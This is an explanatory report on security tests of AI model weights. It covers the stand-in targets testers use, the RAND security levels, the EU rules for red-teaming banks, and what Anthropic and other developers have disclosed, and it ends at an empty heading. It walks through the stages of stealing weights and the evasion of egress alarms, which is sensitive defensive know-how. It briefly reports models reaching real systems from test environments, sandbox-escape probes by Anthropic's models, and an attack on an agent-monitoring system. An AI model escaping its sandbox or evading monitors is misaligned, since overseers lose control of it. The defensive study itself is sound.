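# Stand-in targets in security tests of AI model weights

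## What are model weights, and how is their protection tested?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers adjusted during training, and they encode nearly everything the model can do. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. AI developers therefore hire security specialists, or assign their own staff, to find out whether an attacker could steal the weights. These testers usually target a stand-in, such as a planted secret, a decoy file or a replica of the real system, rather than the actual weights. The developer then uses the result to judge how well the real weights are protected. The reliability of that judgment depends on what stealing weights involves and on what each kind of security test can find.

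A large language model turns a passage of text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored values through layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every word fragment that might come next. The stored values are the weights. Engineers call some of them biases, but a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, counts both as weights. After training, the weights are stored in files. RAND put the size of the leading models of 2024 in the terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes) and expected them to grow.

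A large part of the appeal of stealing weights is that the thief avoids the expense of training a model and pays only to run it, which is cheap. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Having a finished model process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, cost less than half a cent. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, but that is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a skilled person might work it out from the weights.

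*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with that report's first author, who described another attraction of stealing weights. A developer can watch how customers use its model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can run the model out of the developer's sight and train the refusals away. Nevo partly agreed that, in economic competition between countries, stolen weights soon lose their value as better models come out, though even there a theft might be worth years of progress. A model that could help someone do something terrible, however, remains just as able to do that after its successor appears. Stolen copies also can't be recalled. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and pointed to press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

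### Where the copies are kept

The weights of a model in use are held in many places at once. RAND considers five environments. The machines that train the model hold the weights while they are still changing. Researchers need copies to study and adjust. One set of servers runs the model for the company's own staff, and another runs it for the public. An inference server, the machine that answers customers' requests, has to load the weights before it can answer them. In the fifth environment, a separate organisation runs the model for itself on its own premises.

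Long-term storage sits behind all of these, and much of the hardware may belong to a cloud company, whose buildings, staff and network then become part of the defence. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that sharing a cloud server adds another risk, because one customer can sometimes infer things about another's work from traces such as processor use.

A thief needs only the least protected copy of a model's weights. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among its routes of attack and warns that one such copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence. It therefore advises developers to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with restricted access. Weights are suited to this approach. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an organisation can isolate weights as a distinct digital object, whereas the know-how behind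 AI models spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

Encryption protects stored weights better than weights in use, because chips need unencrypted numbers to calculate with. Many of the experts RAND consulted were hopeful about confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data while a processor is working on it. As of mid-2024, RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not ready for production.

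### The stages of a theft

An outsider starts with no access and needs a foothold on some machine, which can be far from the one holding the weights. The breach of the password manager LastPass, one of RAND's examples, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. An attacker may also get in with a fake email, a bribe, or a $180 USB cable containing a hidden radio link. Some attackers go through a supplier. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders hid a back door in a company's software updates, and 18,000 organisations installed it. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attack was probably the work of a Russian state-sponsored group.

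The intruder widens access from the foothold by moving from machine to machine and raising an ordinary user's permissions to an administrator's. The SolarWinds intruders chose more than 200 of the 18,000 organisations for this step and controlled each intrusion manually.

The intruder next has to find out which servers hold the model and which files contain its weights. The number of copies matters again here, because each environment is another place to look. The intruder must then obtain the files in usable form. Encrypted files can't be used without the keys, which a careful developer keeps in a separate management system, and some weights may be stored inside a device that lets software use them but not read them out.

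The attacker then has to move the weights out of the protected environment. RAND considers their large size helpful to defenders because it makes copying easier to notice or prevent. How long the transfer takes depends on the connection and on any egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the environment in a given period. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them an excellent tool that would hardly disrupt legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to that work.

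The thief has to stay unnoticed throughout the theft. The SolarWinds malware was inactive for about two weeks before it contacted its operators, and by Nevo's account the intruders had some 14 months of undetected access. The timing of an alarm matters because defenders can still stop an intruder they detect on an employee's laptop, but it is too late to prevent the loss once the last terabyte is leaving.

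Insiders can skip most of these steps. Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris a hypothetical company that lets fifty employees read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one will stay honest. If their choices are independent, the chance that all fifty stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The figures are only illustrative, but they explain why some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens. Others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

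### Attack vectors and security levels

RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave this sort of reasoning a common vocabulary. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. These include exploiting outdated software, bribery, extortion, military takeover, and indirect methods such as reconstructing a model from its answers. For the vast majority, there is evidence of use in a real attack.

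The experts then scored how feasible each vector was, from 1 to 5, for five classes of attacker. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if it was only one step in a longer attack. A high score therefore does not mean that a complete theft is likely, and RAND acknowledges that scoring vectors one at a time leaves out the attacker's skill in combining them.

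The same five classes of attacker define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level has a list of suggested protections, and the testing is more demanding at higher levels.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Testing added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Mandatory external reviews; rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
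| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Continuous penetration testing; an elite external red team with substantial funding and access to designs and code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Automated and manual attempts to exfiltrate weights; continuing research into attacks on the interfaces to the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for crucial flaws that nobody has yet reported |

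RAND's advice to bring in a third-party red team, outside specialists who imitate attackers with the owner's permission, belongs to SL3, and attempts at exfiltration (moving data out without permission) first appear at SL4. RAND offered its recommendations as guidance, not as a standard, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the scale to algorithmic know-how, with 44 attack vectors, and renamed the original levels "weight security levels" to distinguish the two scales.

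### Scans, penetration tests, red teams and audits

People outside the security trade often use these words interchangeably, but the checks look for different things, and different people know about them.

A vulnerability scan is the most mechanical kind of test. A program identifies the operating system and main applications on each machine and compares them with a database of known flaws. The IT staff normally know about the scan and may open the firewall for it. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for the American standards agency NIST, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) warn that scanners raise many false alarms. Scanners also rate each flaw by itself, so they can rate several minor flaws as low risks even when an attacker could combine them to break in.

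In a penetration test, people look for such combinations by trying to break in with the methods real attackers use. The test often covers a single system or environment. Scarfone and colleagues describe tests that the IT staff know about as cheaper, less risky and more common than covert tests, which only senior management knows about. Covert tests give a better picture of everyday security because the administrators aren't expecting them.

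A red-team exercise tests the people defending a system as well as its defences. The term "red team" originally meant the people who play the enemy in military training, as Central Banking's *ECB presents ‘red team’ guidelines for simulated cyber attacks* explains. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets detailed rules for such exercises at banks and other financial firms. Testers attack live production systems and may target staff and procedures as well as software. The firm's security staff are not told about the test, but a small control team knows and can halt it at any time. During the active phase, which lasts at least twelve weeks, the testers have to get in, move through the systems, act on their objectives and get out. Because real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits, the control team can give the testers a "leg-up" if they get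 stuck, such as access to the internal network.

In an audit, reviewers read policies, network diagrams, firewall rules, system settings and logs, and check whether they agree with one another and with the stated requirements. They don't attack the systems, and the staff know about the audit because they supply the material. Scarfone and colleagues, who call this kind of review an examination, consider it more likely than testing to uncover weaknesses in policy and configuration, because testers have little time and tend to avoid techniques that might disrupt the systems. For model weights, an audit could establish how many people have permission to read them, while a red-team exercise could show whether anyone would notice a person without permission gaining access.

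### From contest flags to professional ones

Testers need some way to prove how far they got, and that proof is usually called a flag, after the outdoor game capture the flag, in which players try to find and carry off a piece of cloth. Computer security enthusiasts borrowed the game's name for a contest at the DEF CON conference in 1996, the first of its kind according to Better Internet for Kids, an EU website. In a computer contest, the flag is a short string of text that the organisers hide in a deliberately flawed program or machine. A player who exploits the flaw can read the string and submit it for points. In another format, each team runs the same flawed services and has to protect its own while stealing flags from its rivals.

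There are now many of these contests. A statistical survey by ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, covered 879 public events. In August 2016, the American defence research agency DARPA held the *Cyber Grand Challenge*, in which seven computer systems played 96 rounds against each other for nearly $4 million in prizes.

Professional testers use the word "flag" more loosely. For the ECB, a flag is an objective the testers must try to reach, such as breaking the confidentiality of a particular system, and the control team should set at least one for every system in the test. The testers' report lists which flags they reached and which they did not. A flag in this sense can be a planted string, a permission gained or a door opened.

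Either way, the flag marks where the testers should stop. Scarfone and colleagues describe the same practice without using the word "flag". Covert tests usually end once the testers have a certain level of access, or when the next step would cause a certain kind of damage. This shows that the damage could have happened without harming the organisation. For many kinds of damage this is convincing enough, since an intruder with full control of a payment system, for example, could plainly have switched it off. It is less convincing for weights, because the omitted step would take a long time and be easy to notice.

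Suppose a developer puts a forty-character file in the same store as a two-terabyte model, and a red team reads it. This shows that the team could get in, widen its access and find the store, which is useful to know. But the file is short enough to copy by hand, whereas someone stealing the model would have to transfer fifty billion times as much data, in readable form, before anyone noticed and cut the connection.

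## Why do testers aim at a stand-in, and what kinds are there?

The red team in that example could close the gap by taking the two-terabyte model as well. A developer might forbid this because somebody could steal the copy from the testers, the transfer could disrupt the service, or a cloud company's contract or export law could prohibit it. These reasons differ in strength, and most are stronger objections to a particular way of running the test than to moving real weights at all.

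### Reasons for sparing the real weights

A successful test of the real weights would leave a working copy of the model on the red team's machines, which may be less well protected than the developer's. A real thief could then steal the model from the testers instead. RAND warns that one less secure copy can undo a whole defence. Deleting the files afterwards only partly helps, because the developer can't be certain that no other copy exists.

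Banks take a similar but smaller risk. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers tell the control team where their equipment is, how they protect it and what precautions they take while data is leaving the bank. They delete the bank's sensitive material from their machines after delivering their final reports. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the EU's detailed rules for such tests, requires secure storage and disposal.

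Precautions of this sort are probably too weak for model weights, but the danger comes from where the copy ends up. If the developer owned the receiving server, or if the testers' software discarded each piece of the file as it arrived, the testers would never hold a complete copy. Some risk would remain, because the test needs a route out of the protected network that can carry a whole model, and a real intruder already inside might find and use it.

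Disruption is a weaker reason to use a stand-in. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and testers can keep the transfer slow enough that customers don't notice, as a careful thief would. Defenders who believe the theft is real could cause more disruption. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) gives examples of an alarm getting out of hand, in which staff shut down critical servers to stop the attack or report it to the police. An AI developer's defenders might likewise take a model offline, but they might also do so in a convincing test with a decoy, so this risk is hardly a reason to avoid targeting the real weights.

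Contracts can be an obstacle if a cloud company limits what its customers may test. Banks also depend on outside suppliers, and the ECB recommends that they make sure their service contracts allow testing on the supplier's equipment, or add such a clause to future contracts. A few of the supplier's staff can also join the control team. A developer could negotiate the same terms, although a cloud company would have good reason to refuse attacks on equipment it also rents to others.

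Export law could apply if the receiving server is abroad or if some of the testers are foreign nationals, depending on the countries involved and the rules at the time of the test. Keeping the server and the people with access to it in the developer's own country would probably avoid most of these legal problems.

These are good reasons to keep a usable copy of the weights away from the testers, but much weaker reasons to leave the transfer out of the test.

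### Four kinds of stand-in

The control team puts a flag on the real system in a place a thief would have to reach, such as the storage that holds the weights. The flag's value as evidence depends on who can read it. If it is in a folder that every engineer can open, reading it doesn't show whether the red team could get into a better-protected folder on the same system.

Testers can also prove that they reached the real weights without copying them. They might list the files with their names and sizes, or read a small part of one. For a stricter proof, the control team picks a random block of a file and the testers return its hash, a short value that is calculated from the block and changes if the block changes at all. The testers have practically no chance of guessing the hash, so a correct answer shows that they could read the block.

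When testers use a decoy, they actually take a file out of the system. The decoy looks like a file of weights but holds nothing of value, so losing it does no harm. A decoy as large as the model puts the same load on the network, while a small one travels the same route but doesn't test limits on how much data can leave. A separate difficulty is that intruders and monitoring software may not mistake the decoy for a real model.

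A replica environment is a separate, often simplified copy of the systems that hold the weights. Testers can carry out an entire theft there and try things that would be too dangerous in production. Their findings apply to the real systems only as far as the replica resembles them.

The table compares the four targets with the stages of a theft. It assumes that the flag and the decoy are in the same storage as the weights, with the same permissions, and that the red team starts outside the network. An assumed-breach test, in which the red team starts inside, skips the foothold stage for every target.

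| Stage of a theft | Flag on the real system | Proof of access to real weights | Decoy file taken | Replica environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a foothold | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Usually skipped |
| Widening access | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised on the copy |
| Finding the weights | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised on the copy |
| Getting them in readable form | Only for a small file | Exercised for the part read | Only if encrypted as the weights are | Only if the copy has the same key system |
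| Moving them out | Skipped | Skipped | Exercised, up to the decoy's size | Exercised with dummy data |
| Staying unnoticed | Until testers read the flag | Until testers read the block | Throughout, if defenders don't know | Skipped, unless the usual defenders watch the copy |

### One engineer's credentials, four tests

Suppose a red team has tricked an engineer into revealing a username, a password and a login code. The engineer is allowed to run jobs on the cluster but not to read the storage that holds the two-terabyte model. The testers log in, find that the job scheduler runs under an account that can read that storage, and take over that account. Their next step depends on which stand-in the test uses.

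If the target is a flag, the testers now only have to open the storage, read the string and send it to the control team. The developer learns that the scheduling program has more power than it needs, and can check the logs to see whether any defender noticed the strange login or the takeover. If the engineer's own account had been able to open the storage, the testers would have had the flag within minutes, and the developer would have learned instead that too many people can read the weights.

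For a proof of access, the control team picks one of the model's two million one-megabyte blocks and asks the testers for the hash of its unencrypted contents. If the developer encrypts the weights in storage, the scheduling account may see only scrambled data, in which case the testers also need the key. They would not meet this obstacle if the target were a flag in plain text. Once they have the key, they can return the correct hash by reading that one block, without moving any of the weights.

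Testers have to plan the transfer of a two-terabyte decoy. If the defenders' software raises an alarm when any account sends more than 50 gigabytes out of the network in a day, testers copying at full speed will trigger it after 2.5 percent of the file. Staying within the limit would take them forty days, and on any of those days the engineer might change the password or a colleague might ask what the job is for. They could copy out a two-gigabyte decoy within minutes without triggering the alarm. A short public summary could describe either test as the successful exfiltration of a decoy.

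In the replica, the engineer's credentials are useless until the control team creates a matching account. The testers can then repeat the takeover and send out two terabytes of random numbers. They can also crash the key system, which nobody would permit in production, to find out whether the storage opens without it. The finding that the scheduling program has excessive permission is useful at once, because the developer can easily check whether the real program has it too. A finding that nobody noticed the transfer is harder to use, because the replica may have had no defenders on duty and no ordinary traffic to hide the transfer in.

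### How European banks choose and pursue a flag

Banks can't let testers empty accounts or stop payments, and European regulators have described in some detail what testers should do instead. National authorities can choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, the ECB's framework for red-team exercises. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the computer security of financial firms, makes similar exercises compulsory for the most important firms. Lawyers call these exercises threat-led penetration tests, because the testers imitate the attackers who seem most likely to target the firm. Significant banks must undergo one at least every three years, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

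The European Commission modelled its rules under DORA on the TIBER-EU framework, which the ECB revised in January 2025 to match them. The Commission's rules also cover companies other than banks, such as payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two previous years, unless the authority decides that a particular company's risks don't justify a test.

The control team chooses the flags while setting the scope of the test, within six months of formal notice from the public authority that oversees it. The team lists the bank's critical functions, such as payments between banks, and the computer systems behind them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) requires the team to write down whether each flag concerns confidentiality, integrity or availability, and what has to happen before the flag counts as reached. The bank's top management and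 the authority both approve the scope document. The leader of the control team and the authority's test managers have to approve any later change to the flags.

Both of the ECB's example flags are actions. For one, testers have to demonstrate that they could delay or stop transactions by disrupting the bank's internal systems for SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. For the other, they have to demonstrate a theft of funds by changing the receiving accounts at the bank's gateway to SWIFT. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Template* (2020), since replaced, gave the ability to start an unauthorised credit transfer as its example. The *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026) from DNB, the Dutch central bank, has the same column for the activity that would demonstrate a compromise, although it calls flags "crown jewels", which suggests objects that a thief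 could carry off.

The word "demonstrate" allows testers to stop early, and in some cases they must. The European Commission forbids them to interrupt a critical function on purpose, so to win the SWIFT flag they have to show that they could have caused an outage, without causing one. In an older version of the *TIBER-EU* framework, copied on the web page *Testing phase*, testers kept the control team informed as soon as a flag was in sight, so that everyone could discuss possible next steps. The current ECB guidance on test plans has only a brief note that testers may need to contact the control team before they go for a flag.

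A bank may add backup or pre-production systems to the scope, but it can't use them to replace live ones. The European Commission accepts that attacks on live systems could cause outages and crashes, and that testers could lose, alter or disclose data. It addresses these risks by regulating the testers, so an outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. The team also needs references from five earlier assignments, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Testers have to remove their back doors at the end, and their tools need switches that shut them off after a set date or outside the agreed systems.

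To keep conditions realistic, the European Commission restricts information about the test to the control team, top management, the authority, the testers and the company that supplies them with intelligence about likely attackers. The control team's members are near the top of the chain for reporting incidents, so they hear when someone detects the testers. The ECB wants them to let the response continue unless it would harm the business or involve outsiders unnecessarily. A bank that improperly tells its defenders about the test may lose the official certificate that the test followed the rules.

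The engineer's credentials in the example above would be a typical leg-up for testers who get stuck. The ECB does not allow leg-ups that give testers direct access to the flag or switch off security controls for them. The testers' report lists every leg-up, so a reader can tell which parts of the route they completed without help.

### Dummy data, test systems and steps that are only discussed

The articles of the Commission's regulation contain no rule about dummy data, but the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) mentions it. In purple teaming, the red team and the defenders (the blue team) work together. During the secret part of the test, this is allowed only if the leader of the control team has suspended the test, there is no other way to continue, and the authority's test manager agrees.

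One form of purple teaming, the collaborative proof of concept, is meant for a weakness that the red team can't safely test alone on production systems, for example because the attempt could damage a critical system or the system is outside the agreed scope. The two teams gather evidence that the attack would work. They may discuss what a step would probably lead to and which protections stand in its way. They usually also test part of the attack by carrying out some of its steps, using dummy data, or running it on a test system.

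According to an older version of the guidance, copied on the web page *Types of purple teaming*, the aim was to show that an attack is feasible without fully performing it. The 2025 edition leaves out that phrase but keeps the methods. In both editions, the control team and the authority's representatives stay closely involved to make sure the proof actually shows a weakness.

"Catch-and-release" is closer to the problem of model weights. The ECB suggests it for a red team that the defenders keep detecting near the end of the test, such as one that has broken into production systems but has not yet exfiltrated the data. The defenders learn that a test is under way. Whenever they detect something suspicious on the agreed machines, they ask the testers whether they caused it, and if so, they unblock the account or machine and let the test continue. For a theft of weights, this would show which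 alarms go off during the transfer, but not whether defenders unaware of the test would have acted on them.

The ECB also allows a war game, in which the defenders know what the flags are and try to protect them. This suits a test that loses its secrecy very early.

After the secret phase, purple teaming is compulsory. Within ten weeks, the defenders and testers review the attack together and explore questions the test left open. They can do this in a tabletop discussion with managers present, asking, for instance, how the bank would have responded if a certain route had worked. They can also try a different attack on the live systems, including one that was too risky earlier, because the defenders can now help.

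The ECB's rules therefore put real attempts on live systems first. Testers use dummy data, test systems and discussion where a real attempt isn't possible, and the bank must disclose this. Its summary for the authority lists the leg-ups and any purple teaming during the secret phase, including the conditions for the purple teaming. With model weights, testers usually plan to use a stand-in from the beginning, so nobody has to explain why a fuller attempt was impossible.

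### How far the bank precedent carries over

Europe's experience with testing banks weakens two of the reasons for not targeting real weights. An outage at a large bank can spread to other banks and their customers, yet regulators insist on tests on live systems. Banks also rely heavily on suppliers, and regulators expect them to get the suppliers' consent to the tests. An AI developer would struggle to argue that its systems are too delicate or its contracts too complicated for any such test.

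The bank precedent is less helpful about the transfer itself, because a bank's flag is so often an action. A tester who can send one euro to the wrong account can probably send a thousand, since both payments need the same permission. In most cases, the demonstration and the crime differ only in the amount. If the bank checks very large sums separately, though, a small payment proves too little about them, much as a small decoy does. With weights, a thief would still have to carry out the whole transfer after the point where the demonstration ends.

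A better comparison is a flag that concerns confidentiality, such as a customer database. Every TIBER-EU test includes at least one scenario in which the attackers go after confidential information, and the 2020 template listed exfiltration as one of the activities that could prove a compromise. None of these documents specifies how much data the attackers must extract. This hardly matters for a bank, because losing even a thousand customer records, which fit into an email attachment, is a serious breach. It matters for model weights, because a thousandth of them is of little use by itself. The model needs nearly all of them to work.

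Testers also have limited time. The twelve-week minimum for the secret phase of a bank test has to cover the break-in and everything after it. In the example with the 50-gigabyte alarm, a cautious transfer would take up nearly half of that minimum, and a real thief could go even more slowly. Real thieves can also bribe or threaten employees, while the ECB wants contracts to forbid testers from doing either. Leg-ups partly make up for these limits. A control team can hand over the access that a bribed employee would have sold, although the test then doesn't measure how hard the bribery would have been.

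In European bank tests, the authority's test manager also checks the flags beforehand and can refuse to recognise a test that broke the rules. A developer that picks its own stand-in and reports its own result lacks this check unless it brings in someone from outside. Even with this check, the ECB gives no pass or fail, and it describes the tests as snapshots, not comprehensive assessments. A developer that treats an uncaptured flag as proof that its weights are safe claims more for the method than the ECB does.

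An AI developer could still adopt the ECB's scoping form almost unchanged. The difficult entry would be the one that defines when the testers have reached the flag. The form would let the developer require them either to read a string in the storage that holds the weights or to move two terabytes to an outside server before any defender responds. A red team that could do the first in an afternoon might fail at the second after three months.

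## What have AI developers disclosed about tests of their weight security?

No AI developer seems to have published an account of a weight-security test that specifies what the testers had to reach or take. A search of company reports, policy pages and press coverage up to early December 2026 found none. The search was most thorough for Anthropic. It was lighter for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, for testing firms such as Irregular, and for the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, so it may have missed an exception there.

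A reader would need to know several details to judge a test of weight security: its target, who carried it out, which systems it covered, whether the defenders knew about it, whether any data left the network, and how it ended. Anthropic has disclosed a few of these details about some of its tests.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic applies stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In May 2025 it applied a stricter set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, though it hadn't established that it did. The security half of the standard is meant to leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main measures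 among more than 100 new controls.

Anthropic ran red-team exercises to find gaps in its controls while working out how thieves might operate. It also has penetration testers and red-teamers probe its "infrastructure and product" for weaknesses that could make the weights less secure. Some of this work is done through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Outside auditors reviewed the first design of the ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions, which Anthropic did not list.

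The table adds two other tests for comparison. One is a bounty for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. The other is a set of probes that Anthropic described in August 2026.

| Test or review | Target | Testers | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercises, by May 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not given |
| Penetration tests and security bug bounty, by May 2025 | Any weakness that could undermine the protection of weights | Experts, not named | "Infrastructure and product" | Not given |
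| Audits of the ASL-3 design, by May 2025 | The design of the controls | Outside auditors, not named | The planned controls | "Important suggestions", not listed |
| Jailbreak bounty, 2025 | A jailbreak that works across many harmful requests | Outside researchers, through the company HackerOne | The filters guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks |
| Probes of sandboxes, 2026 | Weaknesses in the walls of isolated test environments | Anthropic's own models | Sandboxes for training and evaluation | Not given |

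Anthropic did not disclose for any of the security tests whether the defenders knew in advance or whether the testers moved any data out of the network. For the jailbreak bounty in the same 2025 report, it named the target, the partner company and the model, and summarised the result. Anthropic was evidently willing to publish such details when the test concerned misuse of a model rather than theft of its weights.

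Developers have a better reason for secrecy when a test concerns theft, because describing the route a red team took could help a thief until the gap is closed. Anthropic has said that it weighs openness against the need to protect sensitive security details. But this reason hardly applies to disclosing what kind of target was used. An attacker would learn very little from knowing whether testers had to read a short string or copy a two-terabyte file, and outside readers can't interpret the result without knowing this.

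Anthropic's earlier plans were more specific. Its page about the Responsible Scaling Policy still carries a non-binding list of them from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). The company planned to hire a range of outside red teams and penetration testers to simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. It also planned attempts to get into its premises, and honeypots, or traps for intruders, that included fake model weights. The fake weights were meant to catch real intruders, not to serve as targets for testers. In the 2025 report, Anthropic listed honeypots among its measures but did not mention fake weights.

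Under the version of the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic also expected periodic, independent and broadly scoped tests by red-teamers well known in the industry and "recognized in competitive challenges". Success in such contests is a sign of skill at breaking in. It is weaker evidence that someone can move terabytes out of a busy network over several weeks, because competitors have no reason to practise that for a contest lasting a weekend.

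### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

The ASL-3 security standard covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and some insiders. It also covers government-backed hackers who attack many organisations at once with standard methods. Anthropic puts three kinds of attacker out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that single out Anthropic, for example with a new chain of attacks or by recruiting an insider;
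- about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, able to build new attacks from zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about;
- "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access.

Until 14 May 2025, the third exclusion in the policy explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, in the same month that it activated ASL-3.

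Read literally, the definition covers many people. The engineer in the earlier example could run jobs on the cluster but not read the storage that held the model. The cluster processes weights, so this engineer would seem to count as a sophisticated insider, and a theft by the engineer would be out of scope. If a criminal gang tricked the engineer into giving up a password and did the same things on the cluster, the theft would presumably be in scope, even though the two attacks might look identical in the logs.

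A red team that starts with an employee's account could be imitating either the employee or a criminal who stole the password. Only the criminal's success would count against the standard, so if Anthropic publishes whether testers captured a target, it would also need to state whom they were imitating. Anthropic may still defend the routes that the standard excludes. Two-person approval for access to weights, for instance, hinders a dishonest employee as well as a thief with one employee's password.

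### Controls without results

The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on weight security that describes ten controls but no security tests. The controls include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, a second employee's approval for access to weights, a ban on software not approved in advance, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. For public safety reasons, Anthropic redacted a passage about the second employee's approval. It kept the same three groups of attackers out of scope and acknowledged that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

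The entry on outgoing data would be the easiest to check with a stand-in. In May 2025 Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time that getting the weights out before anyone noticed would be very difficult. In February 2026 it wrote that the limits made stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic gave no figure for the limits in either report and did not disclose whether anyone had tried to get a large file past them.

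Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. According to a security commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report again lists ten controls, with much the same descriptions. This time Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, without indicating which six. Readers can tell that most of the controls have known limitations, which the February list didn't convey, but not whether the egress limit is one of the six.

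The commentary also describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in far more detail than any of its security tests. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them send requests to Anthropic's models. They had access to one unreleased model, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of finding out, closed the route the same day and reported that nobody had accessed the weights.

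Anthropic has published similar detail about a test of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Someone from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their developers, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking that system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A company that can publish this much about its monitoring system could probably publish a comparable summary of a test of its weight security, after fixing the worst vulnerabilities found.

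Any test result from 2025 would now be out of date, because Anthropic has since changed its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that Anthropic began in April 2026, after it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, so it's unclear whether any of them involved a simulated theft.

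The probes in the table's last row come from the same post. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes that hold its training and evaluation work. After the 2026 incidents in which models in outside test environments reached real computer systems, it also had unreleased models try to break out of the software that isolates these sandboxes. The target in this exercise is clear, since the model either gets out or it doesn't. But a model escaping a sandbox takes a different route from a thief trying to get into the weight storage, and Anthropic doesn't present the exercise as a test of weight theft.

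### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest

The other large developers' safety frameworks are the most obvious place to look for disclosures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks, from companies that include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Because these are policies, they can commit a company to a level of security or a kind of test, but a company would normally publish test results elsewhere, if at all.

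In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended security controls roughly in line with RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. It recommended SL4 for models able to carry out AI research with little human involvement. A company that closely followed RAND's suggestions for SL4 would have to test its security by trying to exfiltrate weights. But the framework only recommends aligning "generally" with that level, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind has run such tests or would.

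California's law may do little to change this. The frameworks companies publish under it also mainly describe how they manage risk. Anthropic noted in its February report that it addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so its risk reports aren't all it has had to publish.

Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported in September that researchers in a bug-hunting programme had used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's systems behind ChatGPT. The report doesn't establish that they could have taken a model, or how close they came to the weights, because a service like ChatGPT depends on many machines that hold no weights, such as those that manage accounts or store conversations.

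### The December 2026 ratings

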